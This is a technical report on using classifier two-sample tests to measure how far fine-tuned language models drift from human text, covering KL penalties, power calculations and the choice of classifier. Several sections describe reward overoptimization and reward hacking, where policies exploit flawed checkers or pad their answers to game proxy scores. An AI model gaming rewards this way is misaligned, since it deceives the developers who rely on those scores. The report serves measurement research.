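# Measuring how far fine-tuned language models drift from human text with classifier two-sample tests

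## What drift from human text means and why anyone would measure it

A classifier two-sample test is a statistical check of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The tester trains a classifier to tell the sets apart, then checks whether it beats chance on examples held back from training. When one set holds responses from a fine-tuned language model and the other holds text that people wrote, the classifier's success rate gives some indication of how far the model has drifted from human writing. Developers have reason to measure this drift because fine-tuning pushes a model toward whatever scores well, and past some point a higher score may not mean better text.

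### Policies and fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution over responses to each prompt. Researchers call a model viewed this way a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, where a policy maps a situation to probabilities over actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action. Drift is a change in the distribution over responses. One strange answer is weak evidence of drift, because an unchanged policy also produces strange answers occasionally.

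After pretraining on a large body of text, a model usually goes through several kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example responses, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as unit tests for code or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem.

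Whether SFT leaves a model close to human text depends on who wrote the demonstrations. The recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, began with about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used about a million. Lambert describes these as primarily synthetic, with models such as GPT-4o among the sources, so a model trained on them learns mostly to imitate other models.

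### Three distributions and the distances between them

Talk of "drift" easily runs three distributions together. One is what people would write in reply to a prompt. Nobody can compute its probabilities, and all anyone has is a sample, the human corpus. The *reference policy* is a frozen model, usually the starting point of reinforcement learning. The current policy is the model as it stands at some step of training. Suppose that responses to a certain prompt come in just three kinds, with these invented probabilities:

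| Response | People | Reference policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paragraph | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Long paragraph | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bulleted list | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The *density ratio* of a text is its probability under one distribution divided by its probability under another. For a bulleted list, the ratio of the current policy to people is 0.50/0.10 = 5. Given equal numbers of responses from each source, a classifier using this ratio would assign a probability of 5/6 that a list came from the policy. A good classifier estimates density ratios even if it was trained only to tell the two sources apart.

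*Total variation distance* (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. For people and the current policy, the event with the largest difference is "a bulleted list", so the distance is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

*KL divergence* is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over samples from the first distribution:

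$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence from the current policy to people is 0.2 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.75 + 0.5 log 5, or about 0.54 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In the other direction it is 0.41, so the order matters. SFT minimizes the divergence from the demonstrations to the policy, which penalizes the policy for missing anything the demonstrations contain. RLHF normally penalizes the divergence from the policy to the reference policy, which discourages the policy from writing what the reference policy would not. KL also has no upper limit. If people wrote lists in one reply per thousand instead of one in ten, and replaced the other lists with short paragraphs, TV would rise only from 0.40 to 0.50, while KL from the policy to people would rise from 0.54 to 2.80.

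Between the current policy and the reference policy, TV is 0.05 and KL is 0.008, so on a training dashboard the model appears to have hardly moved. But it is still far from human text, and most of that distance was there before reinforcement learning, since the reference policy already had a TV of 0.35 from human text.

The reference policy matters because of the *KL penalty*. Most RLHF runs maximize expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy to the reference policy, where β sets the penalty's strength. Software estimates the divergence by sampling a response from the current policy and subtracting its log probability under the reference policy from its log probability under the current one. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference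 policy and $r$ is the reward. If β is 0.5, a one-point advantage in reward therefore multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by e², or about 7.4. The penalty discourages drift from the reference policy, however far that policy is from human text, and it can fail to prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if those errors are heavy-tailed (extreme errors are not rare enough), some policies can get arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model.

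### Overoptimization

The score that training optimizes is the *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is a better measure of what the developers wanted, but it is usually impractical to compute at every step. *Overoptimization* is training past the point where the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model has improved on the proxy even for new prompts, but the proxy doesn't fully capture what the developers wanted.

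The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and on these labels they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy reward climbed. The gold reward climbed with it for a while, peaked, and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

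$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

α sets the early gain and β, which is unrelated to the penalty strength, sets the later loss. Both depend on the proxy model and the method. The derivative of the first formula is zero at d = α/(2β), which gives the best-of-n peak. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then fit a new experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable change in reward, so they warned against comparing methods by KL.

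*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example of why the gold reward can start to fall during optimization. A model produces three answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 percent acceptability and 40 percent a spurious score, which is high enough for the third answer to rank it first. The reward looks sound on ordinary samples because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third rarely appears. As optimization concentrates the policy on the third answer, average acceptability falls from 0.743 toward 0.4, and the KL divergence from the original model approaches log 50, or 3.9 nats. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches the matching general conclusion that the outcome depends on a proxy's accuracy among high-quality responses, not on its average accuracy.

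Work since 2022 has found the same decline in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters trained with methods such as direct preference optimization, which use preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. A weaker language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and a stronger one regraded the answers every 20 steps. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker grader's score kept rising to 72 percent.

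The stronger grader is also a model and may also be wrong, so *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program could compute the correct answer. The model had to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request, and the program could work out which features of the request mattered. One deliberately flawed proxy reward gave credit for any set of cited features sufficient to settle the decision, so the model could score well by citing nearly all of them. The model trained on this reward ended with a proxy score of 0.940, but its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871.

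In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain in gold reward grows like the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Ten times as much preference data therefore raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 nats. The law fitted their experiments closely, with R² between 97 and 99 percent.

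The classic rise and fall does not always occur, which matters for anyone hoping to use drift as a warning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Khalaf and colleagues showed this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among responses at inference time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the same work as identifying several regimes under stated conditions, including steady improvement and immediate decline. An imperfect proxy does not by itself force a decline, because a proxy that overstates every score by the same constant still ranks all responses correctly.

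Harm can also come early, while the measured drift is still small. In the legal-reasoning run of *Better Call Reward* (2026), accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33 between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. If that KL is an average per token, as is common in training software, the divergence over a whole answer would be much larger. The early drop is a loss of only 14 answers, but the damage was not due to chance, since accuracy on 320 examples was down by 0.43 by the end of training.

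### The idea and where it comes from

Overoptimized text often looks odd. The final answers in *Better Call Reward* were 86 words longer than at the start and full of citations and legal jargon. Yang and colleagues' medical model collapsed into template-like responses late in training. Lambert lists stock openings such as "Certainly!" among the common signs of overoptimization in early chat models. These examples suggest the idea this report examines, that a policy has not drifted far if a classifier cannot tell its text from human text. The test is attractive because it needs only samples, and samples are all anyone has of the human distribution.

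The test's weak point is its classifier. Failure to find a difference may only mean that this classifier could not find it with this much data. The padded explanations in the access-control experiment had unremarkable word counts and were recognizable because they cited eight features where three would do. A classifier that relied mostly on length and formatting might have missed them.

The statistical part of the idea goes back at least to Friedman's *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing*, presented at a physics-statistics conference in 2003. Classical tests for comparing two samples lose power quickly when each observation has many measured attributes. Friedman proposed labeling the observations by sample, training any classifier on them, and comparing the scores it gave to each group, which reduces the problem from many dimensions to one. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample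 Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) revived the approach with neural networks, gave it its present name, and proposed using it to judge the output of generative models.

By then machine learning researchers had arrived at the same technique by another route. In a generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, one network produces samples and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real data. The first network trains until the discriminator can no longer do so. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that the discriminator is implicitly running a two-sample test. Imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, has used a classifier in much the same role. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an Arbital post, traces this to a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng. The method alternates between finding a classifier that separates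 the expert from every strategy tried so far and finding a new strategy that the classifier labels as the expert's.

That post is one of several in which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether imitation could make AI systems safe. According to Arbital's *Against mimicry*, imitation is appealing because a perfect copycat never does anything its user would not do. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* adds an evaluator, Eva, who guesses whether a piece of work came from a person or from the AI system. If Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, taking one would immediately expose the system, since the person would be very unlikely to do it. The argument depends on how good Eva's judgment is, which is the same weak point as before.

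Christiano's own objection is more serious. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but can also fail in a way that looks just like the person's failures. The KL divergence from the robot to the person is lowest when the robot fails every time, at log 20, or about 3 nats. If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. Yet anyone would prefer the slow, successful robot. Closeness to human behavior can conflict with quality, so a measure of closeness cannot be read as a measure of quality.

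*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) still uses the idea, but as a training signal, multiplying the usual RLVR reward by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the response. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent, while plain RLVR collapsed into exploiting the flaw. This is encouraging evidence that a human-versus-model classifier can detect something relevant to overoptimization. However, this use differs from measurement because the policy trains against the classifier, which makes the classifier another proxy that the policy can overoptimize.

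Anyone who runs or judges such a measurement needs to know whether the policy's text differs from the human corpus, how large the difference is in units that allow comparison between checkpoints or models, and whether the difference is harmful. With enough data, the answer to the first question is almost bound to be yes. Friedman warned in 2003 that such tests "will nearly always reject given enough data".

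## Running the test step by step

The procedure that Lopez-Paz and Oquab give for the test has five steps.

1. Label each human text 0 and each policy text 1, with equal numbers of both, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set. For any text, it should output an estimate of the probability that the label is 1.
4. Run the classifier on the test set, count a probability above one half as a guess of "policy", and compute the accuracy of the guesses.
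5. Compute a p-value, the probability of an accuracy at least this high if the two distributions were identical. Reject equality if the p-value is below a level fixed beforehand, often 0.05.

The tester can try any number of settings on the training set, for instance by cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. The tester must not use the test set to make these choices, because picking the best of ten classifiers by test accuracy would tend to give a score above chance even if none of them could tell the two kinds of text apart.

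### Where the p-value comes from

Suppose the policy and the people really do write from the same distribution. A text then carries no information about its label, and since the classifier did not train on the test texts, each of its guesses has a one in two chance of being right. With n independent test texts, the number of correct guesses follows a Binomial(n, 1/2) distribution, which has mean n/2 and variance n/4. Accuracy is that number divided by n, so its mean is 1/2 and its variance is (n/4)/n², or 1/(4n). For large n the distribution is close to normal, and the distance from chance in standard deviations is

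$$z=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12}{1/(2\sqrt{n})}=2\sqrt{n}\,\left(\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12\right)$$

If the classifier labels 224 of 400 test texts correctly, its accuracy is 56 percent. The standard deviation is 0.025, so z is 2.4 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.008. If there were no difference, accuracy this high would occur about once in 120 runs. The test is one-sided because only accuracy above chance is evidence of a difference.

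The exact binomial probability here is 0.009, so the normal approximation does little harm. It is less accurate with small test sets, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, advises against it below a few hundred data points. With 31 of 50 texts correct, the approximation gives p = 0.045, below the usual 0.05 threshold, while the exact calculation gives p = 0.059. Any statistics package computes the exact value, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

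The calculation also requires equal numbers of human and policy texts. If 70 percent of the test texts came from the policy, a classifier could reach 70 percent accuracy by labeling every text "policy".

Lopez-Paz and Oquab checked the false alarm rate by drawing both samples from the same normal distribution, with sample sizes from 25 to 10,000 and 100 repetitions of each. At the 5 percent significance level, the rate stayed at or below 5 percent, apart from random variation. They then ran the test on 5,903 papers from the machine learning conference NIPS, using a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, a significance level of 0.01 and 500 trials. The table shows the share of trials in which the test rejected the hypothesis that both samples came from the same distribution, alongside the result for a kernel test. The kernel test compares the average similarity of texts within each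 sample to the average similarity between samples.

| Categories compared | Test-set size | Classifier test | Kernel test (quadratic-time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference, both samples | 215 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Bayesian inference and deep learning | 216 | 1.00 | 0.906 |
| Bayesian inference and learning theory | 138 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian inference and neuroscience | 394 | 1.00 | 0.952 |
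| Learning theory and deep learning | 149 | 1.00 | 0.876 |
| Learning theory and neuroscience | 146 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row compares samples with no real difference between them, and the classifier test raised one false alarm in 500 trials. The other rows are easy contrasts, such as neuroscience papers against learning theory papers, which use different vocabulary. Perfect power on these rows is therefore weak evidence that the test can detect small changes in style. The first row's check is worth repeating on the human corpus, by randomly splitting it in two many times and running the whole pipeline on each pair of halves. If the test rejects equality much more often than the chosen level allows, something in the pipeline is wrong.

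### Sampling from the policy

A language model's output depends on its decoding settings as well as its weights. The main setting is temperature, which sharpens the model's token probabilities below 1 and flattens them above 1. At temperature 1, with no rule that excludes unlikely tokens, the software samples from the policy itself. Any other setting samples from a different distribution, and the difference can be large. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) compared 2,000 human texts with counterparts written by the small open model Llama-3.2-3B under 37 decoding settings. On a measure of lexical diversity, the human texts scored 95, while the model's texts scored 121 at temperature 1 and 28 at temperature 0.5.

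Temperature 1 is the right choice for measuring what training did to the policy. Comparing the text users receive with human text requires the deployed settings. In both cases, the settings must stay the same for every checkpoint, or a change in decoding will look like drift. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so alters the model's behavior and can bias the result.

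The next decision is how many samples to draw for each prompt. Miller separates the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. Extra samples per prompt reduce only the second part. In an example where prompts vary uniformly in difficulty, a second sample per prompt cuts the total variance by a third, and unlimited samples would cut it by two thirds. Doubling the number of prompts cuts the variance in half. Adding prompts is therefore better than adding samples per prompt, if human answers to the new prompts exist. If they don't, extra policy samples can still be used to train the classifier.

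If people and the policy answered the same prompts, it usually makes sense to give the classifier each prompt along with its response. For example, a policy might refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones, while people do the reverse. If there were as many harmless requests as harmful ones, the two sets of responses might look much alike without their prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) accordingly defines its comparison of language models over pairs of prompt and completion.

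### Splitting by prompt and author

A random split is safe only if the texts are independent, and texts in a collection rarely are. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* (Schreiber and Krekelberg, 2013) demonstrated the problem on simulated brain scans. The underlying signal was noise, but scans taken close together resembled each other and usually shared a label. Random splits put neighboring scans in both the training and the test set, so the classifier scored well above 50 percent. When whole blocks of scans were held out, median accuracy fell to 50 percent.

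Authors create the same problem in text. A person with thirty forum posts has recognizable habits, and a classifier trained on twenty-five of those posts can label the other five "human" without learning anything about human writing in general. Policies cause it too, since ten samples for one prompt may be near copies of each other. The remedy is to split the data by group, so that all responses to a prompt are on the same side, as are all texts by one author. A search for near-duplicates should then catch any that are still on both sides. If a few prolific authors link most of the prompts together, dropping some of their texts is easier than finding a split that satisfies both rules.

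The human corpus may also overlap with the policy's training data. A policy that had memorized its demonstrations would then seem closer to human text than it is. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest comparing a model's samples with its training data and, separately, with fresh data from the same source. The two results should be similar.

### When to shuffle labels instead

The binomial formula covers the accuracy of one classifier on one set of independent test texts. For other designs, the usual choice is a permutation test, which derives the null distribution from the data. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, describe the steps. The tester computes the statistic with the true labels, shuffles the labels, computes it again, and repeats this many times. With R shuffles, the p-value is

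$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels}}{R+1}$$

Adding 1 counts the true labeling as one of the possible arrangements, so p is never zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.001.

With a single split, a tester can keep the trained classifier and shuffle only the labels of the test set, which takes seconds even with a large model. In cross-validation, every text is used for training at some point, so each shuffle requires retraining the classifier and repeating any tuning that used the labels. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease*, a study of brain recordings, repeated its entire procedure 1,000 times for this reason. The binomial formula can't replace these shuffles because it assumes that the results are independent. When Schreiber and Krekelberg tested each block ten times and treated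 the results as independent, 16 percent of their pure-noise experiments came out significant at the 5 percent level.

How to shuffle depends on which prompts the two sources answered. If they answered the same ones, then under equality the responses to any one prompt are interchangeable, and the tester should shuffle labels within each prompt. With one human answer and ten policy samples, that means picking one of the eleven texts at random to carry the human label. (With such uneven numbers, the statistic should average the accuracy on human texts and the accuracy on policy texts.)

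If the sources answered different prompts, all the responses to a prompt share a label, and the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. The tester then has to shuffle labels across whole prompts instead of single responses. Schreiber and Krekelberg found that shuffling single labels produced too many false positives in this situation, while shuffling whole blocks brought the false positive rate back to the correct 5 percent.

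*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a correction from survey statistics in which m texts per prompt multiply the variance by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where ρ is the correlation between results for the same prompt. Suppose the 400 texts in the earlier example came from 40 prompts, with all ten texts for a prompt from the same source, and ρ was 0.3. The variance would be 3.7 times as large, so the same 56 percent accuracy would give a z of 1.25 instead of 2.4, and a p-value of about 0.11 instead of 0.008. Such corrections are common. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one.

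If the two sources respond to different prompts, the classifier can also succeed by recognizing the subject of the prompt. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) handles this by weighting one sample by an estimated density ratio of the prompts. Using the same prompts for both sources avoids that estimate. Shuffling can't correct for human texts that share an author, because policy samples have no authors. The simplest solution is to keep one text per author in the test set.

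### Choosing a classifier

Any classifier gives a valid test, but each can find only some kinds of difference.

| Classifier | Input | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Which words occur in the text | Readable weights, quick to retrain | Ignores word order |
| Linguistic features | Counts of grammatical and stylistic features | Each difference has a name | Limited to the features on the list |
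| Frozen embeddings | A vector from a pretrained model | Needs less training data | Hard to interpret, misses what the vector omits |
| Fine-tuned transformer | The full sequence of tokens | Can pick up most kinds of difference | Needs the most data, may rely on trivial artifacts |

Simple inputs can work surprisingly well. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, a 2026 evaluation, fitted a logistic regression to features from the linguist Douglas Biber's work on registers, such as speech and news. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The AUROC was above 0.9 in every register. A fine-tuned transformer can do very well with moderate amounts of text. Dubois and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, on half of their texts and reached 96 percent accuracy on the other half when the model text was sampled at temperature 1.

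A classifier can be too sensitive to help compare models. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested image generators on raw pixels, accuracy was nearly perfect for good and bad generators alike, because all of them left faint checkerboard patterns in their images. The test could rank the generators only after the images had passed through a frozen network pretrained on natural photographs. In text, a stray space or an unusual quotation mark could have the same effect. A fine-tuned transformer classifier might separate human from model text perfectly on that detail alone, which would make the score useless for comparing checkpoints. Frozen embeddings may be less sensitive to such details, though this depends on the encoder.

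A ready-made detector of AI text is a poor replacement for a freshly trained classifier. Dubois and colleagues tested Binoculars, a detector that needs no training and relies on how predictable a text is to two language models. Its AUROC was 0.99 at temperature 0.5 and 0.02 at temperature 1.1. At the higher temperature it still separated the two groups, but it nearly always rated human text as more likely to be AI-written. Their own RoBERTa classifier, trained on a mixture of decoding settings, fell to an average accuracy of 72 percent when the human test texts came from a different news source. A classifier is specific to the human corpus and policy samples it was trained on, so each comparison needs a newly trained one.

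A sensible plan for most purposes is to name one classifier in advance as the main test, probably a fine-tuned transformer if there is enough text, and also run a simpler one to help explain the result.

### Choosing a statistic

Accuracy is easy to understand, but it discards information by reducing each probability to a yes or no. Rosenblatt and colleagues deduced from earlier theory that an accuracy test using a linear classifier and half the data for testing needs at least 6.3 times as many samples as a classical comparison of means to reach the same power in large samples. In real brain scans, a comparison of means found 1,232 informative regions, while an accuracy test found 441. They simulated only differences in means, which favors the classical test, and a policy's text can differ from human text in other ways. Still, rounding probabilities loses information with text too.

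AUROC avoids the rounding by using the order of the scores. If a classifier gives every human text a 0.6 probability of coming from the policy and every policy text 0.7, it labels everything "policy" and its accuracy is 50 percent, but its AUROC is 1. AUROC also doesn't depend on the proportions of the two sources, so it is better to report when sample sizes vary.

A third option is the mean log-odds over the policy texts, which Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) proposed in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*. With equal numbers from each source it is

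$$W=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\hat p(x_i)}{1-\hat p(x_i)}$$

where p̂(x) is the classifier's probability that text x came from the policy. If those probabilities are accurate, the odds equal the density ratio, and W estimates the KL divergence from the policy to people. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, implies that no test with the same false alarm rate could then have more power. A policy text with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.2 to the sum and one with 0.51 adds 0.04, whereas accuracy counts them equally. In their comparison on normal data, each accuracy test had less power than the log-odds test with the same classifier.

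Classifiers are often overconfident. One policy text with a probability of 0.999999 adds 13.8 to the sum and can dominate it, so capping the probabilities is wise. W also has no simple null distribution, so it requires a permutation test.

Holding out a test set leaves less text for training. Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero (2022), in *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, note that Friedman's original version avoided this by scoring the same texts it had trained on. Rosenblatt and colleagues explain that this fails with flexible models, which can fit their training data almost perfectly under both the true labels and any shuffled ones, so the scores can't show whether the two sets of texts differ. For classifiers that are quick to train, they recommend training on many random resamples and scoring the texts that each resample leaves out, which gave more power than ordinary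 cross-validation. With a transformer, a single held-out set is usually more practical.

### Finding out what differs

A small p-value doesn't show which differences the classifier found. To find them, the tester can sort the test texts by the classifier's estimated probability that each came from the policy, then read those at both ends. The policy texts with the highest probabilities show the policy's distinctive patterns most clearly, and the human texts with the lowest show what the policy seldom writes. Policy texts that the classifier confidently labels "human" are also useful because they show where the policy still writes like people.

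Simple classifiers show more directly which features separate the two samples. In the conference-paper experiment, the most active features for Bayesian inference were word stems such as "markov" and "carlo", and those for learning theory were stems such as "inequ" and "hilbert", so the test had separated the papers by subject. *Modeling the Arrival Time of Information-Bearing Events in Natural Language*, a 2026 study, trained a logistic regression on the rate at which new words appear through a text. The opening of the text was especially important for distinguishing model text from human text.

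Explanations found this way are guesses until someone tests them. Suppose the twenty policy texts with the highest probabilities all end with an offer of further help. The tester can cut the closing sentence from every text in both sources, retrain the classifier, and run the test again on fresh samples. If accuracy drops from 80 percent to chance, the classifier was relying on the closing sentences. If it drops only to 75 percent, the classifier is relying mostly on other differences. Cai and colleagues ran a similar check on positive and negative film reviews. After they removed the 50 most influential words, including "worst" and "excellent", their test still detected a difference between the two sets with 75 reviews in each.

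## How many samples are needed to detect a difference

A classifier two-sample test that finds no difference may have used too few texts to detect one. A test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference, depends on the number of held-out texts and on the trained classifier's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over an unlimited supply of new texts.

### The power formula

Write the true accuracy as 1/2 + ε. For n held-out texts and a significance level α, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate power as

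$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}-\tfrac12 z_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α. At the 5 percent level, z is 1.645.

The formula compares two bell curves of measured accuracy. The first shows accuracy under equality and is centered on 1/2. The test rejects equality when accuracy exceeds 1/2 + 1.645/(2√n), which is 54.1 percent for 400 texts. The second curve is centered on the classifier's true accuracy, 1/2 + ε, with a standard deviation of √(1/4 − ε²)/√n. Power is the share of this second curve that lies above the threshold. In the formula, ε√n is the strength of the evidence, z/2 is the value it has to exceed, and the denominator is the noise. A classifier with a true accuracy of 56 percent would exceed the threshold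 on 400 texts about 78 percent of the time.

Solving for n gives the number of held-out texts needed at the 5 percent level, counting both sources:

| True accuracy | Texts for 80% power | Texts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 20 |
| 70% | 37 | 50 |
| 60% | 150 | 210 |
| 55% | 620 | 850 |
| 52% | 3,900 | 5,300 |
| 51% | 15,500 | 21,400 |

When the classifier's accuracy is close to chance, a test with 80 percent power needs roughly 1.55/ε² texts, where ε is the accuracy minus 0.5. Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of texts needed. Tightening the significance level from 5 to 1 percent has a smaller effect, raising the requirement at 55 percent accuracy from 620 texts to about 1,000.

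These figures assume one planned test on independent texts. Testing many checkpoints requires a stricter significance level, and dependence between texts can also increase the number of texts needed. In the earlier example with ten texts per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the variance was 3.7 times as large, so a test that needs 620 independent texts would need about 2,300.

The table can also be used to find the smallest true accuracy that a given number of samples can reliably detect. With 400 held-out texts, a test has 80 percent power only if the classifier's true accuracy is about 56 percent or more, and a tester who finds no difference should report that figure along with the p-value. The conference-paper contrasts were easy to detect, because near-perfect power with 138 held-out papers at the 1 percent level requires a true accuracy of roughly 70 percent or more.

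Human texts are usually scarcer than policy samples, since a policy can generate as many as needed. Extra policy samples in the test set help only up to a point. If the statistic averages the accuracy on human texts and the accuracy on policy texts, unlimited policy samples remove the noise from the policy texts but not from the human texts. At best, 200 human texts with unlimited policy samples give about the same precision as 400 of each.

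### Dividing texts between training and testing

The ε in the formula describes the classifier that the tester trained. Suppose the best possible classifier could tell the sources apart 70 percent of the time, but the trained one manages 55 percent. The test then needs 620 held-out texts instead of 37, even though the policy's distance from human text is the same. With 200 texts, the test's power would be about 41 percent, so a result of "no difference" would be weak evidence that the policy matches human text.

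More training data usually makes the classifier better but leaves fewer texts for testing. *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning* (2019) calls this the main drawback of classifier tests, because a classifier with too little training data probably won't find the signal, and a small test set can't confirm it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a flexible classifier finds more complicated patterns than a simple one but needs more training data, which leaves less for testing.

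A case with a known formula shows the size of the effect. Fisher's linear discriminant represents each text as a list of d numbers, estimates each source's average, and assigns a new text to the nearer one after adjusting for how the numbers vary together. Assume that both sources are normally distributed with the same known covariance, and that their means are Ψ standard deviations apart. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, use an older result for the discriminant's accuracy after training on m texts from each source:

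$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\Psi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2d/(m\Psi^2)}}\right)$$

With unlimited training data the square root becomes 1, leaving the accuracy of the best possible classifier. Take 1,000 texts from each source, d = 1,000 (a typical size for a text embedding) and Ψ = 0.6. The best possible accuracy is then 62 percent. Putting the formula's accuracies into the power formula gives:

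| Training texts per source | Held-out texts per source | True accuracy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 51.6% | 38% |
| 500 | 500 | 53.4% | 70% |
| 900 | 100 | 54.5% | 35% |

The classifier trained on 900 texts per source is the best of the three, yet it gives the weakest test. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) proved in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, the journal version of the same work, that an even split between training and test texts maximizes power in this setting. They don't know whether that holds when the covariance must be estimated, and nobody has shown it for fine-tuned transformers, but an even split is a sensible default. A tester can improve on it by running a pilot, with cross-validation inside the training set, to check whether accuracy is still rising as texts are added. If accuracy has leveled off, further texts belong in the test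 set.

### The price of using accuracy

Ramdas and colleagues found that training a linear discriminant to test for a difference mostly doesn't reduce the test's power. They had expected it to, because the discriminant has to estimate a direction in d dimensions, while the test only has to establish whether the two means differ. For small differences, the power of the discriminant's accuracy test depends on nΨ²/√d, where n is the number of texts per source. The power of the best possible test depends on the same quantity. The accuracy test is therefore rate-optimal, which means that a better test can reduce the required sample size only by a constant factor.

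For a fixed Ψ, the number of texts needed to learn an accurate classifier grows in proportion to d, but the number needed to detect a difference grows only a little faster than √d. A test can therefore detect a difference over many texts even when its classifier is barely better than guessing on any single text.

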